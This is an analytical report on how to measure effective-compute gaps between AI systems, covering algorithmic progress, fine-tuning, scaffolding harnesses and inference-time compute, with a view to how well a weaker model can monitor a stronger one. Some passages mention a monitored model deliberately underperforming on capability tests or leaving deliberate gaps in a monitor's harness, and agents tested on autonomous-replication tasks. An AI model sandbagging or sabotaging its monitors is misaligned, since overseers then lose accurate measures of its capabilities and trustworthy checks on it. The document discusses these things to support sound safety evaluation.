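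Gundlach and colleagues estimate total progress by multiplying the gains from individual changes. At the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they attribute a factor of 352 to the move from LSTMs to Kaplan-scaled Transformers, 3.7 to the Chinchilla correction and about 2.6 to everything else. The product is 3,360 for 2012 to 2023, and the first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate total progress at perhaps a factor of 20, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

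Gundlach and colleagues' total of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, but this ratio understates the gap because the two figures cover different periods. At 2.83 times per year, the rate they derive from the older estimate, eleven years would compound to about 90,000. Their formal definition of the multiplier is the saving, but the figure they use for the move from an LSTM to a well-proportioned 2017-style Transformer, 1,309, is evidently a catch-up factor. Their fitted coefficients give a catch-up factor of about 1,400 for that move and a saving of about 235. Counted as a saving, their total would be about 600.

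The extrapolation is a more serious weakness. The largest Transformer in the scaling runs had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. The lines must be extended by about five orders of magnitude to reach 2023 budgets. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents 25% larger or smaller while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held the fitted coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. Holding the loss fixed is the fairer test, because it keeps the curve close to the losses they measured.

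Tuning could change the exponents too. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so a better recipe might make the LSTM's curve steeper and the multiplier smaller. Gundlach and colleagues did make some effort to tune the LSTM. They used one layer because two did worse at every size, and they removed dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) because that lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The measured multiplier could also be too small, because they trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and Ho and colleagues note that Transformers may have a larger advantage on long texts.

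According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the earlier version of the paper estimated a multiplier of more than 20,000 by extending the lines to 10²³ FLOP. The current version stops at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and estimates 3,360, but with the current exponents, the change in endpoint accounts for only about a factor of two of the drop. The claim that the Transformer's lead grows with scale has better support than any particular total. The lead grows within or close to the range of the experiments, and an earlier study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs.

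### Bias in the historical data

A separate objection applies to any estimate drawn from models that companies chose to build. Some developers have better methods than others, and they choose their budgets knowing how good their methods are. Ho and colleagues' equation instead treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) works out how this affects the data half of the equation.

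If developers with better methods also use more training data, the fit attributes some of the benefit of their methods to the data, so it overestimates the value of data and underestimates progress in methods. The bias reverses if developers with better methods use less data. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible. A strong engineering team may be good at both collecting data and designing algorithms, but a company already ahead on algorithms may feel little pressure to collect more data.

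In simulations with the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' collection, a true rate of 45% a year came out as 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures seriously, because they depend on how much quality varies between developers.

One piece of evidence suggests that the published rate of progress is too high. The exponent for data is around 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate is inversely proportional to this exponent, so Whitfill calculates, as a first pass, that progress was overstated about ninefold. Whitfill adds that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

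The factor of nine applies to the growth rate, so dividing 22,000 by nine would be wrong. If the whole estimate needed this correction, a ninefold lower rate over the same period would give 22,000^(1/9), or about 3. Gundlach and colleagues measured more than that on tiny models, so the full correction is implausibly large. A partial correction could still change the total by orders of magnitude.

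Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 estimate, writes in Epoch AI's post that Whitfill's argument is a potentially devastating rebuttal. He accepts that much of the measured progress may have come from scaling up a few innovations. But he objects to how far Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate, and notes that a gain might depend on scale over some ranges of scale and not others.

### The argument that the gains come from data

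Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the improvement that remains after accounting for compute, because most of it comes from better training data. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so their experiments can't test this claim. Ho and colleagues' statistical method can't test it either, because it can't separate better data from better use of data.

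In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest budget, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 relative to the oldest, and the newest model recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together cut it by a factor of about 15, well below the product of the two, which is about 44.

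These results are compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' findings. Patel and Han's oldest recipe is GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their comparison starts after the largest jump that Gundlach and colleagues found. Patel and Han found a small gain from newer recipes, much as Gundlach and colleagues did from newer Transformer components. The two studies also measure different things, and training text chosen to improve answers to exam questions may not reduce the loss on ordinary web pages.

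Patel and Han doubt that their ratio would hold for large models. Large models can absorb almost any text, so they benefit less from filtering than small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. Strict filtering may also leave so little text that developers must repeat it many times. The Pile, one of their collections, did worse than OpenWebText, but they expect it to overtake at larger budgets because it contains far more text. Forethought cites a study, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that the benefit of filtering falls as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. If so, filtering has a lower exponent than the baseline, and a multiplier measured on small models would overstate the gain for large ones. Patel and Han also think many improvements to model recipes matter mainly because they stop very large training runs from failing, a benefit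 that a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP would miss.

Ho gives some weight to both explanations, but he thinks better data explains recent progress more easily, because capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little. Part of the apparent gain may come from how people count compute. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That gives a multiplier of more than 30, but only if the count leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on.

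### Reporting a multiplier that changes

The safest way to report a multiplier is at a stated level of performance. At a fixed loss or score, there is only one ratio between the compute the two methods need, so the saving and the catch-up factor are the same. If the multiplier is reported at a compute budget instead, readers need to know whether that budget is the old method's or the new one's.

A multiplier measured at one compute level can't show whether the gain depends on scale. A report should give the multiplier at two or more levels, or the fitted exponents, and say which values were measured on trained models and which were extrapolated. For extrapolated values, it should also show how much the result changes when the exponents vary by a plausible amount and the curve still passes through the measured points. A report could say, "In tests on models of up to 29 million parameters,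 a modern Transformer needed about 7 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, and this multiplier grew 1.9-fold for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute."

The baseline should be a method that someone would still use at the scale in question, trained on a named collection of text. For two present-day language models, this means a recent Transformer recipe, and every comparison in a series should use the same one. If an older baseline is unavoidable, the two curves' exponents are enough to convert the multiplier to a recent baseline. On the fits above, a multiplier of 10 on the LSTM's curve becomes 10^0.72, or about 5, on the modern Transformer's.

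## Counting gains from fine-tuning, tools and scaffolding

Few people use a language model straight out of its initial training. Developers fine-tune it to follow instructions, connect it to search engines and code interpreters, and run it inside scaffolding that plans its steps and checks its work. A multiplier between deployed systems has to include these additions. Otherwise, two products built on the same model would have a multiplier of 1 even if only one could finish a programming project.

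The additions also take little compute. Davidson and colleagues find that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute of the initial training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. Few organisations could afford that, but anyone with access to a model can write a better prompt or scaffold for it. People who trained neither model can therefore change the gap between two systems after both models are finished.

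### Gains and costs in the first survey

Davidson and colleagues sort post-training enhancements into five groups: tools, prompts, scaffolding, methods for choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. For each one they estimate the compute-equivalent gain, the one-time cost as a share of the original training compute, and the running cost per answer as a multiple of the plain model's. These are some of their estimates:

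| Enhancement | Gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; over 7 on question answering; none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Memory retrieval (looking up similar text) | 43 on one text collection; 8 to 17 on another; almost none on two more | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
| Few-shot prompting (solved examples in the prompt) | over 26 on one test; about 2 on two others | none | 5 to 50 |
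| Trained verifier | over 26 on mathematical word problems | 0.05% | 200 |
| LATS agent | over 10 on HumanEval; about 400 on HotpotQA | none | about 80 on HumanEval |
| InstructGPT | over 3,900 on human preference; over 130 on three tests; none on many others | 0.31% | 1 |

The gains come from different kinds of comparison. Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to call a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train. But the two models come from different families, so some of the gap may be due to their training data or design. The question-answering system and the translator are also trained models, but the 0.1% figure covers only the fine-tuning of Toolformer.

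The verifier estimate is cleaner because both models belong to the GPT-3 family. The 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a fine-tuned copy of it, the verifier, picked the one most likely to be correct. This beat the 175-billion-parameter model answering directly. The larger model had also been fine-tuned on the same kind of problem, so the gain of 26 comes from adding a verifier to a fine-tuned model. The gain would probably be larger against a model with no fine-tuning.

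LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) is a scaffold in which a model tries several actions at each step, judges the results, reflects on its failures and searches further from the most promising point. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary few-shot prompting. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, relying on outside estimates because the true figures aren't public. Running LATS takes up to 80 model calls, because it makes five attempts at each of up to eight levels, with two calls per attempt.

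The figure of 400 on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, is much weaker. GPT-3.5 scored 32 with an older scaffold called ReAct and 71 with LATS, a difference of 39 points. With plain prompting, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had about ten times the training compute, so the multiplier is 10^(39/15), or about 400. A slope of 20 points per tenfold increase in compute would have given 89, and a slope of 10 points nearly 8,000. Davidson and colleagues call their estimate very uncertain because it rests on two data points. The slope also comes from plain prompting, while the 39 points separate two scaffolds. GPT-4 might have gained more or less than 15 points over GPT-3.5 if both had used ReAct.

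InstructGPT is GPT-3 after two further rounds of training, first on examples of people following instructions and then by reinforcement learning against a model of what human raters prefer. Measured by the raters' preferences, the first round was worth more than a 30-fold increase in model size and the second more than a 130-fold increase. The estimate of 3,900 is the product of the two. The largest model in the comparison was only about 130 times the size of the smallest, so no two models differed in size by a factor of 3,900. Multiplying the gains is valid only if each would stay as large at the effective scale reached through the other, and nobody tested that. Giving plain GPT-3 a good prompt was also worth more than a 130-fold increase. Multiplying by that gain as well would put InstructGPT's gain over an unprompted GPT-3 above 500,000-fold.

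Davidson and colleagues add that rater preference overstates InstructGPT's gains because the reinforcement learning optimised for rater preference directly. The factor of 130 is better supported, because the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the GPT-3 model with 175 billion on a test of truthfulness and two tests of summarising.

### Narrow gains and the "average task"

For most enhancements in the table, the gain on one test is more than ten times the gain on another. Toolformer can use a translator but shows no significant improvement in translation. An enhancement with a gain of 20 on arithmetic therefore makes a system do arithmetic like one trained with 20 times the compute, but it may not have that effect on any other task.

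Some enhancements are broader. Step-by-step reasoning helps on many kinds of task, though most on mathematics and logic. Davidson and colleagues expect the planning and error correction of agent scaffolds to be useful across many domains. A narrow technique may also transfer with some work. For example, a developer could train a verifier for laboratory instructions as well as for word problems, but this would be a new enhancement, and someone would have to measure its gain separately.

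Davidson and colleagues avoid averaging over tasks. Eli and Joel, who extended the survey for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI models, needed a single trend over time and so had to estimate gains on an "average task". They had good reason to want a trend, because if someone steals a model or its developer releases it openly, other people will keep adding enhancements to it for years. But they list the ill-defined average task among the serious limitations of their analysis, and conclude that the existing data is insufficient for a forecast. They recommend testing directly on benchmarks relevant to dangerous capabilities. Gains in supervision should likewise be measured on the relevant task, which for a monitor that reads code is finding flaws in code.

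A gain may also be available to only one of the systems being compared. Orca is a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests, for an estimated effective-compute gain of about 10 times. Davidson and colleagues point out that this technique can't improve the largest existing models, because it needs a better model as the teacher. It can therefore only narrow the gap between a weak system and a strong one.

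### When no plain model can do the task

Voyager is a scaffold that lets GPT-4 play Minecraft. It writes code for each skill, saves the code that works in a library, and builds complicated actions out of simpler ones. Another system connects GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and can look up how to synthesise a substance, write instructions for a robot and detect failures in its own code. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it can't move a character or a pipette no matter how much compute was used to train it.

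The multiplier is undefined when the plain model scores zero at every amount of compute. Calling it infinite would not help distinguish good agents from bad ones, because every agent that can do the task at all would get the same multiplier. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues give no estimate for many of the scaffolds they describe.

One way around the problem is to find tasks that plain models can also attempt, such as the programming problems in HumanEval, but this works in only a few domains. The more promising remedy that Davidson and colleagues propose is to compare one agent scaffold with another. This amounts to changing the baseline. A researcher would choose a simple reference scaffold, run it with models of several sizes trained by one method, and fit a curve q(C) through the scores. If a new scaffold scores s with a model of training compute C, its gain over the reference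 scaffold is

q⁻¹(s) / C.

The HotpotQA comparison comes close to this, but it would also need ReAct scores for GPT-4 and at least one other model, so that the slope describes ReAct rather than plain prompting.

This remedy also has limits. A gain over a reference scaffold can't be combined with a gain over a plain model, because the two are measured against different curves. The reference scaffold must also work with the smaller models, and often it doesn't. The smallest versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools, and step-by-step prompting helps large models more than small ones. Finally, the tasks must not be too hard for every model in the range. A 2023 study cited by Davidson and colleagues tested four agent scaffolds on tasks related to autonomous replication. They generally managed the easiest tasks, such as searching a computer's files for a password, but none could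 create a Bitcoin wallet, and the reference curve for that task would also have been flat at zero.

The same approach gives a usable multiplier for two deployed agents. The curve for one reference scaffold converts each agent's score to an effective-compute value, and the ratio of the two values is the multiplier. If the curve doesn't reach one of the scores, it is better to report the two success rates without a multiplier.

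### Why gains do not multiply

Most deployed systems use several enhancements at once. Davidson and colleagues doubt that multiplying the published gains gives the combined effect, because the product would soon become implausibly large. They expect diminishing returns when several enhancements are used for the same task, but had too little data to check.

In experiments on very small models, Gundlach and colleagues checked whether separate gains multiply when combined. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. Both figures include the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. For the four updates to the 2017 Transformer alone, the product was 3.55, but using all four together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33.

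Almost all of the discrepancy comes from the four updates, because the product is too high by a factor of 2.7 for these alone and by about the same factor for the whole set. The products are too high whether Gundlach and colleagues use fitted training curves or individual ones, but the size of the error is uncertain. With individual curves, the combined gain is 2.7 instead of 1.33 for the four updates, and 5.9 instead of 7.9 for the total.

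Gundlach and colleagues removed one component at a time from a modern design, so each component got credit for how much worse the others worked without it. They explain the result by comparing it to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The old engine might do worse there than in the Model T because nothing around it fits, so this test would overestimate the value of modern engines.

Most of the survey's gains were measured the opposite way, by adding one enhancement to a model that lacks it. Multiplying these gains can overstate the total when enhancements correct many of the same mistakes. If each of two enhancements is worth a factor of 4 when added alone, but together they are worth 8, the product of the separate gains is 16. Multiplying the losses from removing components can overstate the total for a different reason, which is that the components depend on each other. If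 each of two components is worth 2 when added alone, but together they are worth 8, removing either one loses a factor of 4, and the product is again 16. Multiplying the gains from adding each of these components alone would give 4, which is too low.

Testing the finished system measures the total gain. To find each part's contribution, one can add the parts in order and use the same baseline curve to convert the score at each stage into effective compute. The ratios between successive stages then necessarily multiply to the total. But the gain attributed to each part depends on the order, so a report of the scaffold's gain should include what the system already had when the scaffold was added.

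The errors can be large. Suppose that plain models gain 20 points on a test for every tenfold increase in training compute. Plain model B scores 40%, and plain model A, with ten times as much compute, scores 60%.

- Fine-tuning alone raises A to 68%, which is worth 10^(8/20), or 2.5.
- A scaffold alone raises A to 72%, which is worth 10^(12/20), or 4.
- Fine-tuning and the scaffold together raise A to 74%, which is worth 10^(14/20), or 5.

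The finished system A is 34 points ahead of plain B, so the multiplier is 10^(34/20), or about 50. This is the tenfold difference in training compute times the combined gain of 5. Multiplying the separate gains instead would give 10 × 2.5 × 4, or 100.

A worse mistake is to count gains twice, which is easy to do when the figures come from different documents. Suppose an analyst finds the score of 74% on the developer's website and correctly calculates a multiplier of 50. The analyst then reads that the product uses fine-tuning and a scaffold, looks up their gains, and multiplies by 2.5 and by 4. The result of 500 is too high because the 74% score already included both gains. Analysts can avoid this by listing what each system used during the test and applying no further gain for anything on the list.

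The comparison with plain B is also fair only if people will use B without fine-tuning or a scaffold. If the same fine-tuning and scaffold raise B from 40% to 60%, the gap between the finished systems is 14 points and the multiplier falls from 50 to 5.

### Harnesses that stronger models build for weaker ones

Most of the survey's evidence is from 2020 to 2023. For newer systems, Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that moving from conventional models to reasoning models, which developers optimise to think for longer, was equivalent to increasing training compute about tenfold, but made each answer substantially more expensive.

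In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (August 2026), Qian, Zhao and colleagues measured how scaffolding affects more recent models, using scaffolding written by other AI models. They call the code around a model a "harness". A "builder" model received 195 labelled questions, 5% of the full set, and instructions for calling a fixed "target" model. It could write any code, test it on the labelled questions, and revise it. The researchers then ran the finished harness on all 3,900 questions. The questions come from four benchmarks about what characters in a story believe or want, for instance where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away.

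The main target was GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, which scored 48.8% when asked directly. With a harness it averaged 76.3% over 57 runs, and every run beat the direct score. It scored 91.2% with the best of these harnesses, which GPT-5.5 built, and 93.9% with a harness that people had designed for this kind of question. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a harness.

GPT-5.4-mini improved even with harnesses it built itself, averaging 68.1%, which is more than GPT-5.4 scored alone. Stronger models generally built better harnesses, and more reasoning effort also helped. Harnesses built by Anthropic's Opus 4.7 averaged 71.1% at its lowest reasoning effort and 85.6% at its highest.

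The harness gave GPT-5.4-mini an effective-compute multiplier larger than the ratio of GPT-5.4's training compute to its own. Qian and colleagues do not estimate either model's training compute, so this lower bound has no numerical value. It would also apply only to these benchmarks.

A more basic difficulty in assigning a multiplier is that fixed rules in the harness code can answer most questions without consulting the target model, GPT-5.4-mini. In the best run, rules answered 86% of the questions. In one of the runs by Opus 4.7, they answered practically all of them, for a score of 87.9%. Replacing GPT-5.4-mini in that system with a much larger or smaller model would give the same score, so a curve of score against the target's training compute would be flat. In that run, the test measured how well Opus 4.7 had worked out the structure of the questions.

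The share of questions handled by code varied across the four benchmarks. On BigToM, where many answers depend only on whether a character saw a change, code handled about 94% of the questions on average, and several builders reached 100% accuracy. On MuMA-ToM, which involves free-form dialogue, code handled only about 36%. GPT-5.4-mini still improved there from 46.9% to an average of 87.6% with the harnesses Opus 4.7 built at its highest effort. Some of the benefit therefore came from helping the model through clearer prompts, smaller steps and strict answer formats, though the averages don't show how much.

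Checking another AI's work is probably harder to reduce to rules than BigToM is, and someone building a monitor may not have 195 labelled examples of real sabotage. The study's remaining errors also occur where accuracy matters most for a monitor. With the best harnesses, accuracy on one benchmark dropped from 99.9% on plain factual questions to 70.0% on questions about the most deeply nested beliefs, and it was lower for stories that involved deception.

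### What this does to a fixed gap

Qian and colleagues also had five of the builder configurations write harnesses for Google's Gemini-3.5-flash, which scored 76.1% without one. With these harnesses it averaged 87.1%, a gain of 11 points. GPT-5.4-mini gained 26 points with the same builders. Nearly all of Gemini's improvement came from BigToM. On the two benchmarks where it was already strongest, its average score fell slightly, because the extra rules and prompts changed answers that had been right. Across models and benchmarks, the gain from a harness tended to be larger where the model had more errors to fix.

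The gap between the two models therefore depends on the tools and scaffolding each one is given. The last column below shows the effect on a multiplier, using an invented slope of 20 points per tenfold increase in training compute. The scores are from Qian and colleagues.

| GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.5-flash | Gemini's lead | Multiplier at the assumed slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| no harness, 48.8% | no harness, 76.1% | 27.3 points | 23 |
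| average harness, 75.0% | average harness, 87.1% | 12.1 points | 4 |
| best harness, 91.2% | best harness, 93.9% | 2.7 points | 1.4 |
| no harness, 48.8% | best harness, 93.9% | 45.1 points | 180 |
| best harness, 91.2% | no harness, 76.1% | −15.1 points | 0.2 |

The same two models are 180 times apart in one row and in reverse order in another. The multiplier in the third row is small partly because of the test, since both systems score near the top and the harness code may account for much of their performance. But whatever slope is assumed, a gap in effective compute depends on the complete systems being compared and the tasks they are given, not just on the models' training.

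This partly helps supervision, because a developer can strengthen a weak monitor without training a new one, and can even use a stronger model to do it. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 81.3% with harnesses built by Gemini-3.5-flash, more than Gemini scored without a harness. But if the model under suspicion builds the monitor's harness, someone has to check it for deliberate gaps. That may be feasible, since the harnesses Opus 4.7 wrote at its highest effort averaged roughly 1,000 to 1,300 lines of code, which a person can read. Better harnesses can also strengthen the monitored system, and its users may have more reason to build them.

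### Errors from poor elicitation

A test score reflects both what a system can do and how well the testers brought it out. GPT-5.4-mini scored 41.2% on MMToM-QA, where each question has two possible answers and guessing would give about 50%. This suggests the model lost points to misread questions or badly formatted answers as well as to missing ability. One common trap was telling whether a question asked for the most or least likely option. Harnesses with code to handle this averaged 9 points higher than those without it, though they may also have been better in other ways.

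Suppose that systems A and B score d_A and d_B points below what good elicitation would achieve. On a log-linear curve that rises b points per tenfold increase in compute, the measured multiplier is then

M_measured = M_true × 10^((d_B − d_A)/b).

When b is 20, a 10-point shortfall in the stronger system's score makes the gap look 3.2 times smaller than it is, and the same shortfall in the weaker system's score makes it look 3.2 times larger. Equal shortfalls cancel, but there is little reason to expect them. A developer usually knows its newest model best and spends the most effort on it, while the older or smaller model gets a standard prompt. In the harness study, both models got the same plain prompt, and the weaker one fell much further short of what it could achieve.

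When one AI system monitors a stronger one, underestimating the stronger system is more dangerous than overestimating it, because an inadequate monitor then appears adequate. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower bound, because better enhancements may follow. They argue for a safety buffer for the same reason. A model that deliberately underperforms would make the result an even larger underestimate. The monitor's developers, however, choose its prompts, tools and harness, so they should test it exactly as they will use it and give it no credit for what a better harness might do.

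Even careful elicitation leaves some noise. When Qian and colleagues repeated the same combination of builder, platform and target, the average scores had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and in the worst case they ranged over 20.1 points, usually because of a logical error in a hand-written rule. At 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, that range equals a tenfold difference in compute. Scores on the 195 labelled questions predicted the final scores closely, so building two or three harnesses and keeping the one with the best validation score is an easy way to avoid the worst results.

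## Counting inference-time compute

A system's score also depends on how much work testers let it do on each problem. Testers usually limit this inference-time compute by capping the number of tokens a model may read and write. Raising the cap can matter as much as switching to a better model. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found that with 2 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete hacking tasks that would take a human 3.1 hours. With 10 million tokens, it could complete tasks that would take a human 10.5 hours.

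Performance is a function of two budgets, p(C, I), where C is training compute and I is inference-time compute per problem. A baseline curve shows how p changes with C at one value of I. Measuring the gap between two systems requires fixing I for each of them.

### The exchange rate

Suppose researchers test several models from one family at several inference budgets. They can plot training compute against inference compute, both on log scales, and draw a curve through the combinations that give the same score. The slope of this curve gives the exchange rate r, the number of tenfold increases in inference compute that make up for one tenfold cut in training compute.

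If scores rise by b_C points per tenfold increase in training compute and b_I points per tenfold increase in inference compute, then r = b_C/b_I. If r is 1.5, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 10^1.5, or about 32, times as much inference compute to reach the same score. At that r, a tenfold increase in inference compute raises the score as much as multiplying training compute by 10^(1/r), or about 4.6.

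Let C_A and C_B be the two systems' effective compute when both have the same inference budget. If they then receive different budgets, I_A and I_B, and r is constant, the multiplier becomes

M = (C_A/C_B) × (I_A/I_B)^(1/r).

In practice r is constant only over a limited range. Curves of equal performance tend to be L-shaped, because beyond some point more of either training or inference compute cannot make up for less of the other.

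Jones (2021) made an early measurement in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, training about 200 neural networks to play Hex. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, and Jones varied the size of this tree from 1 to 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a 15-fold increase in search, which makes r about 1.2. Jones had not expected search to substitute for training so easily, and suggests it does because search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

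Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, extended the Hex experiments and found that the rate depends on how well the program plays. For weak programs, r was about 1.6. Close to perfect play it was about 0.7, because larger networks could not improve much further without more search. They also looked at language and vision models, and offered these rules of thumb:

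| Kind of task | Extra inference | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or very concrete skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks where attempts are cheap to make and to check | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The last row is the least certain. It comes from coding and formal mathematics, and Villalobos and Atkinson extended a fitted curve over twice the range of their data to get it.

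### The AlphaCode calculation

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system for programming contests. For each problem, AlphaCode writes up to a million candidate programs, discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement, and submits ten of the rest.

Davidson and colleagues compare two AlphaCode models, one with 284 million parameters and one with 8.7 billion. The larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train. With a million samples per problem, the small model solved more problems than the large one with 1,000. A thousandfold increase in samples therefore helped more than a 100-fold increase in training compute.

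If this gain is spread evenly over the three tenfold increases in samples, each increase is worth at least 100^(1/3), or about 4.6, times the training compute. At that rate, a system 10 times behind in training compute could catch up by drawing at most 10^1.5, or about 32, times as many samples. This is an upper limit because the small model outperformed the large one and might have tied it with fewer samples.

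The difference in compute is smaller than the difference in the number of samples. A model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so each of the small model's samples takes about a thirtieth as much compute as one of the large model's. Its million samples took about 33 times as much compute as the large model's thousand. A compute-optimal model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, so 32 times as many samples would take about 10 times as much compute.

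The solve rates published by Li and colleagues show that the exchange rate gets worse as the budgets grow. These are their results for a model with about 1 billion parameters and for the 8.7-billion-parameter model, which took about 17 times as much compute to train:

| Samples per problem | 1B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.4% | 16.9% |
| 10,000 | 17.3% | 22.6% |
| 100,000 | 21.5% | 27.1% |
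| 1,000,000 | 24.2% | 30.1% |

By interpolation, the 1B model needs about 8 times as many samples to match the 9B model's first result, and about 25 times as many to match its second. To match the third, it would need more than 100 times as many, even if it kept gaining 2.7 points per tenfold increase in samples. Over this range, r rises from about 0.75 to 1.7. The 9B model starts with a higher score and gains more from each increase in samples, so the 1B model falls further behind as both budgets grow.

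### When nothing can check the answers

Drawing many samples helps only if there is a way to pick out a right answer. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 63% for 100 attempts and almost 100% for 1,000. But if nothing distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, the developer has to submit one at random, and the chance of success stays at 1% however many attempts the model makes.

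AlphaCode depends heavily on its example tests, which eliminate about 99% of the samples. A wrong program can still pass them, which is one reason the gains shrink when the system may submit only ten programs. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that under this limit, extra samples can replace only about a factor of 10 in training compute, and that this takes about 28 times more inference compute. The small AlphaCode model made up for a factor of 100 in training compute, so their estimate is evidently rough.

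Even a perfect checker doesn't guarantee that more samples will keep improving results. Villalobos and Atkinson found that Minerva's results on mathematics problems levelled off after a certain number of samples, even when one correct answer among them counted as success. They expect checking to be easy mainly where the goal is concrete and formal, possibly including hacking and chip design. The AlphaCode rate should not be applied to essay writing, medical advice or judging whether another model's behavior is suspicious.

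### What reasoning models gained

Reasoning models write out one long chain of thought instead of drawing thousands of separate samples, and developers train them by reinforcement learning to use it well. The earlier estimate that this was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute comes from *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, Epoch AI, 2025).

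An S-shaped baseline curve fitted to OpenAI's GPT models was used to calculate each reasoning model's compute-equivalent gain over the model it was probably built on. For o1 and GPT-4o, the gain on GPQA Diamond was about 9. The calculation was repeated with two mathematics tests and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

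Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate the gain from training from the gain from longer thinking. Each accounted for about half of the total on a log scale, or a factor of about 3. Extended thinking made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer. By these figures, each tenfold increase in tokens had the same effect as multiplying training compute by 2.4 to 3.2, compared with at least 4.6 for each tenfold increase in AlphaCode's samples. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, so some of the gain credited to training also came from inference.

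The tenfold estimate is also uncertain because Ho and Berg had few data points and had to guess which model each reasoning model was built on. They didn't adjust for other improvements in pretraining, which could make their estimate too low. About a tenth of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no gain from reasoning, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken. Scores on most of the rest rose by more than five points, but easily checked tasks are overrepresented among benchmarks.

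Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses the estimate to explain how a newer model could be better with less training. In its illustration, new reasoning techniques allow $20 million of pretraining to achieve what previously took $200 million, with $2 million of post-training in both cases. The factor of 10 applies when comparing a reasoning model with a conventional one, but much of it cancels between two reasoning models, and any remaining difference is already reflected in their scores.

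### Larger budgets for current models

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates the exchange rate from published results for recent models. The best models in one group reached 70% on GPQA Diamond with about 111,000 tokens, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,000, which makes r about 1.2. Both values fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range for language tasks. The comparison is loose because the groups contain models from different developers and dates, and the smaller models may have had better training methods.

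A comparison within one model family gives less regular results. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train. Ruiloba Portilla compared them at three levels of reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but which model gained more from thinking longer depended on the test. The larger model gained about five times as many points per additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, while the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of conversational agents. Giving both models more tokens would therefore widen the gap on SciCode and narrow it on tau2-bench.

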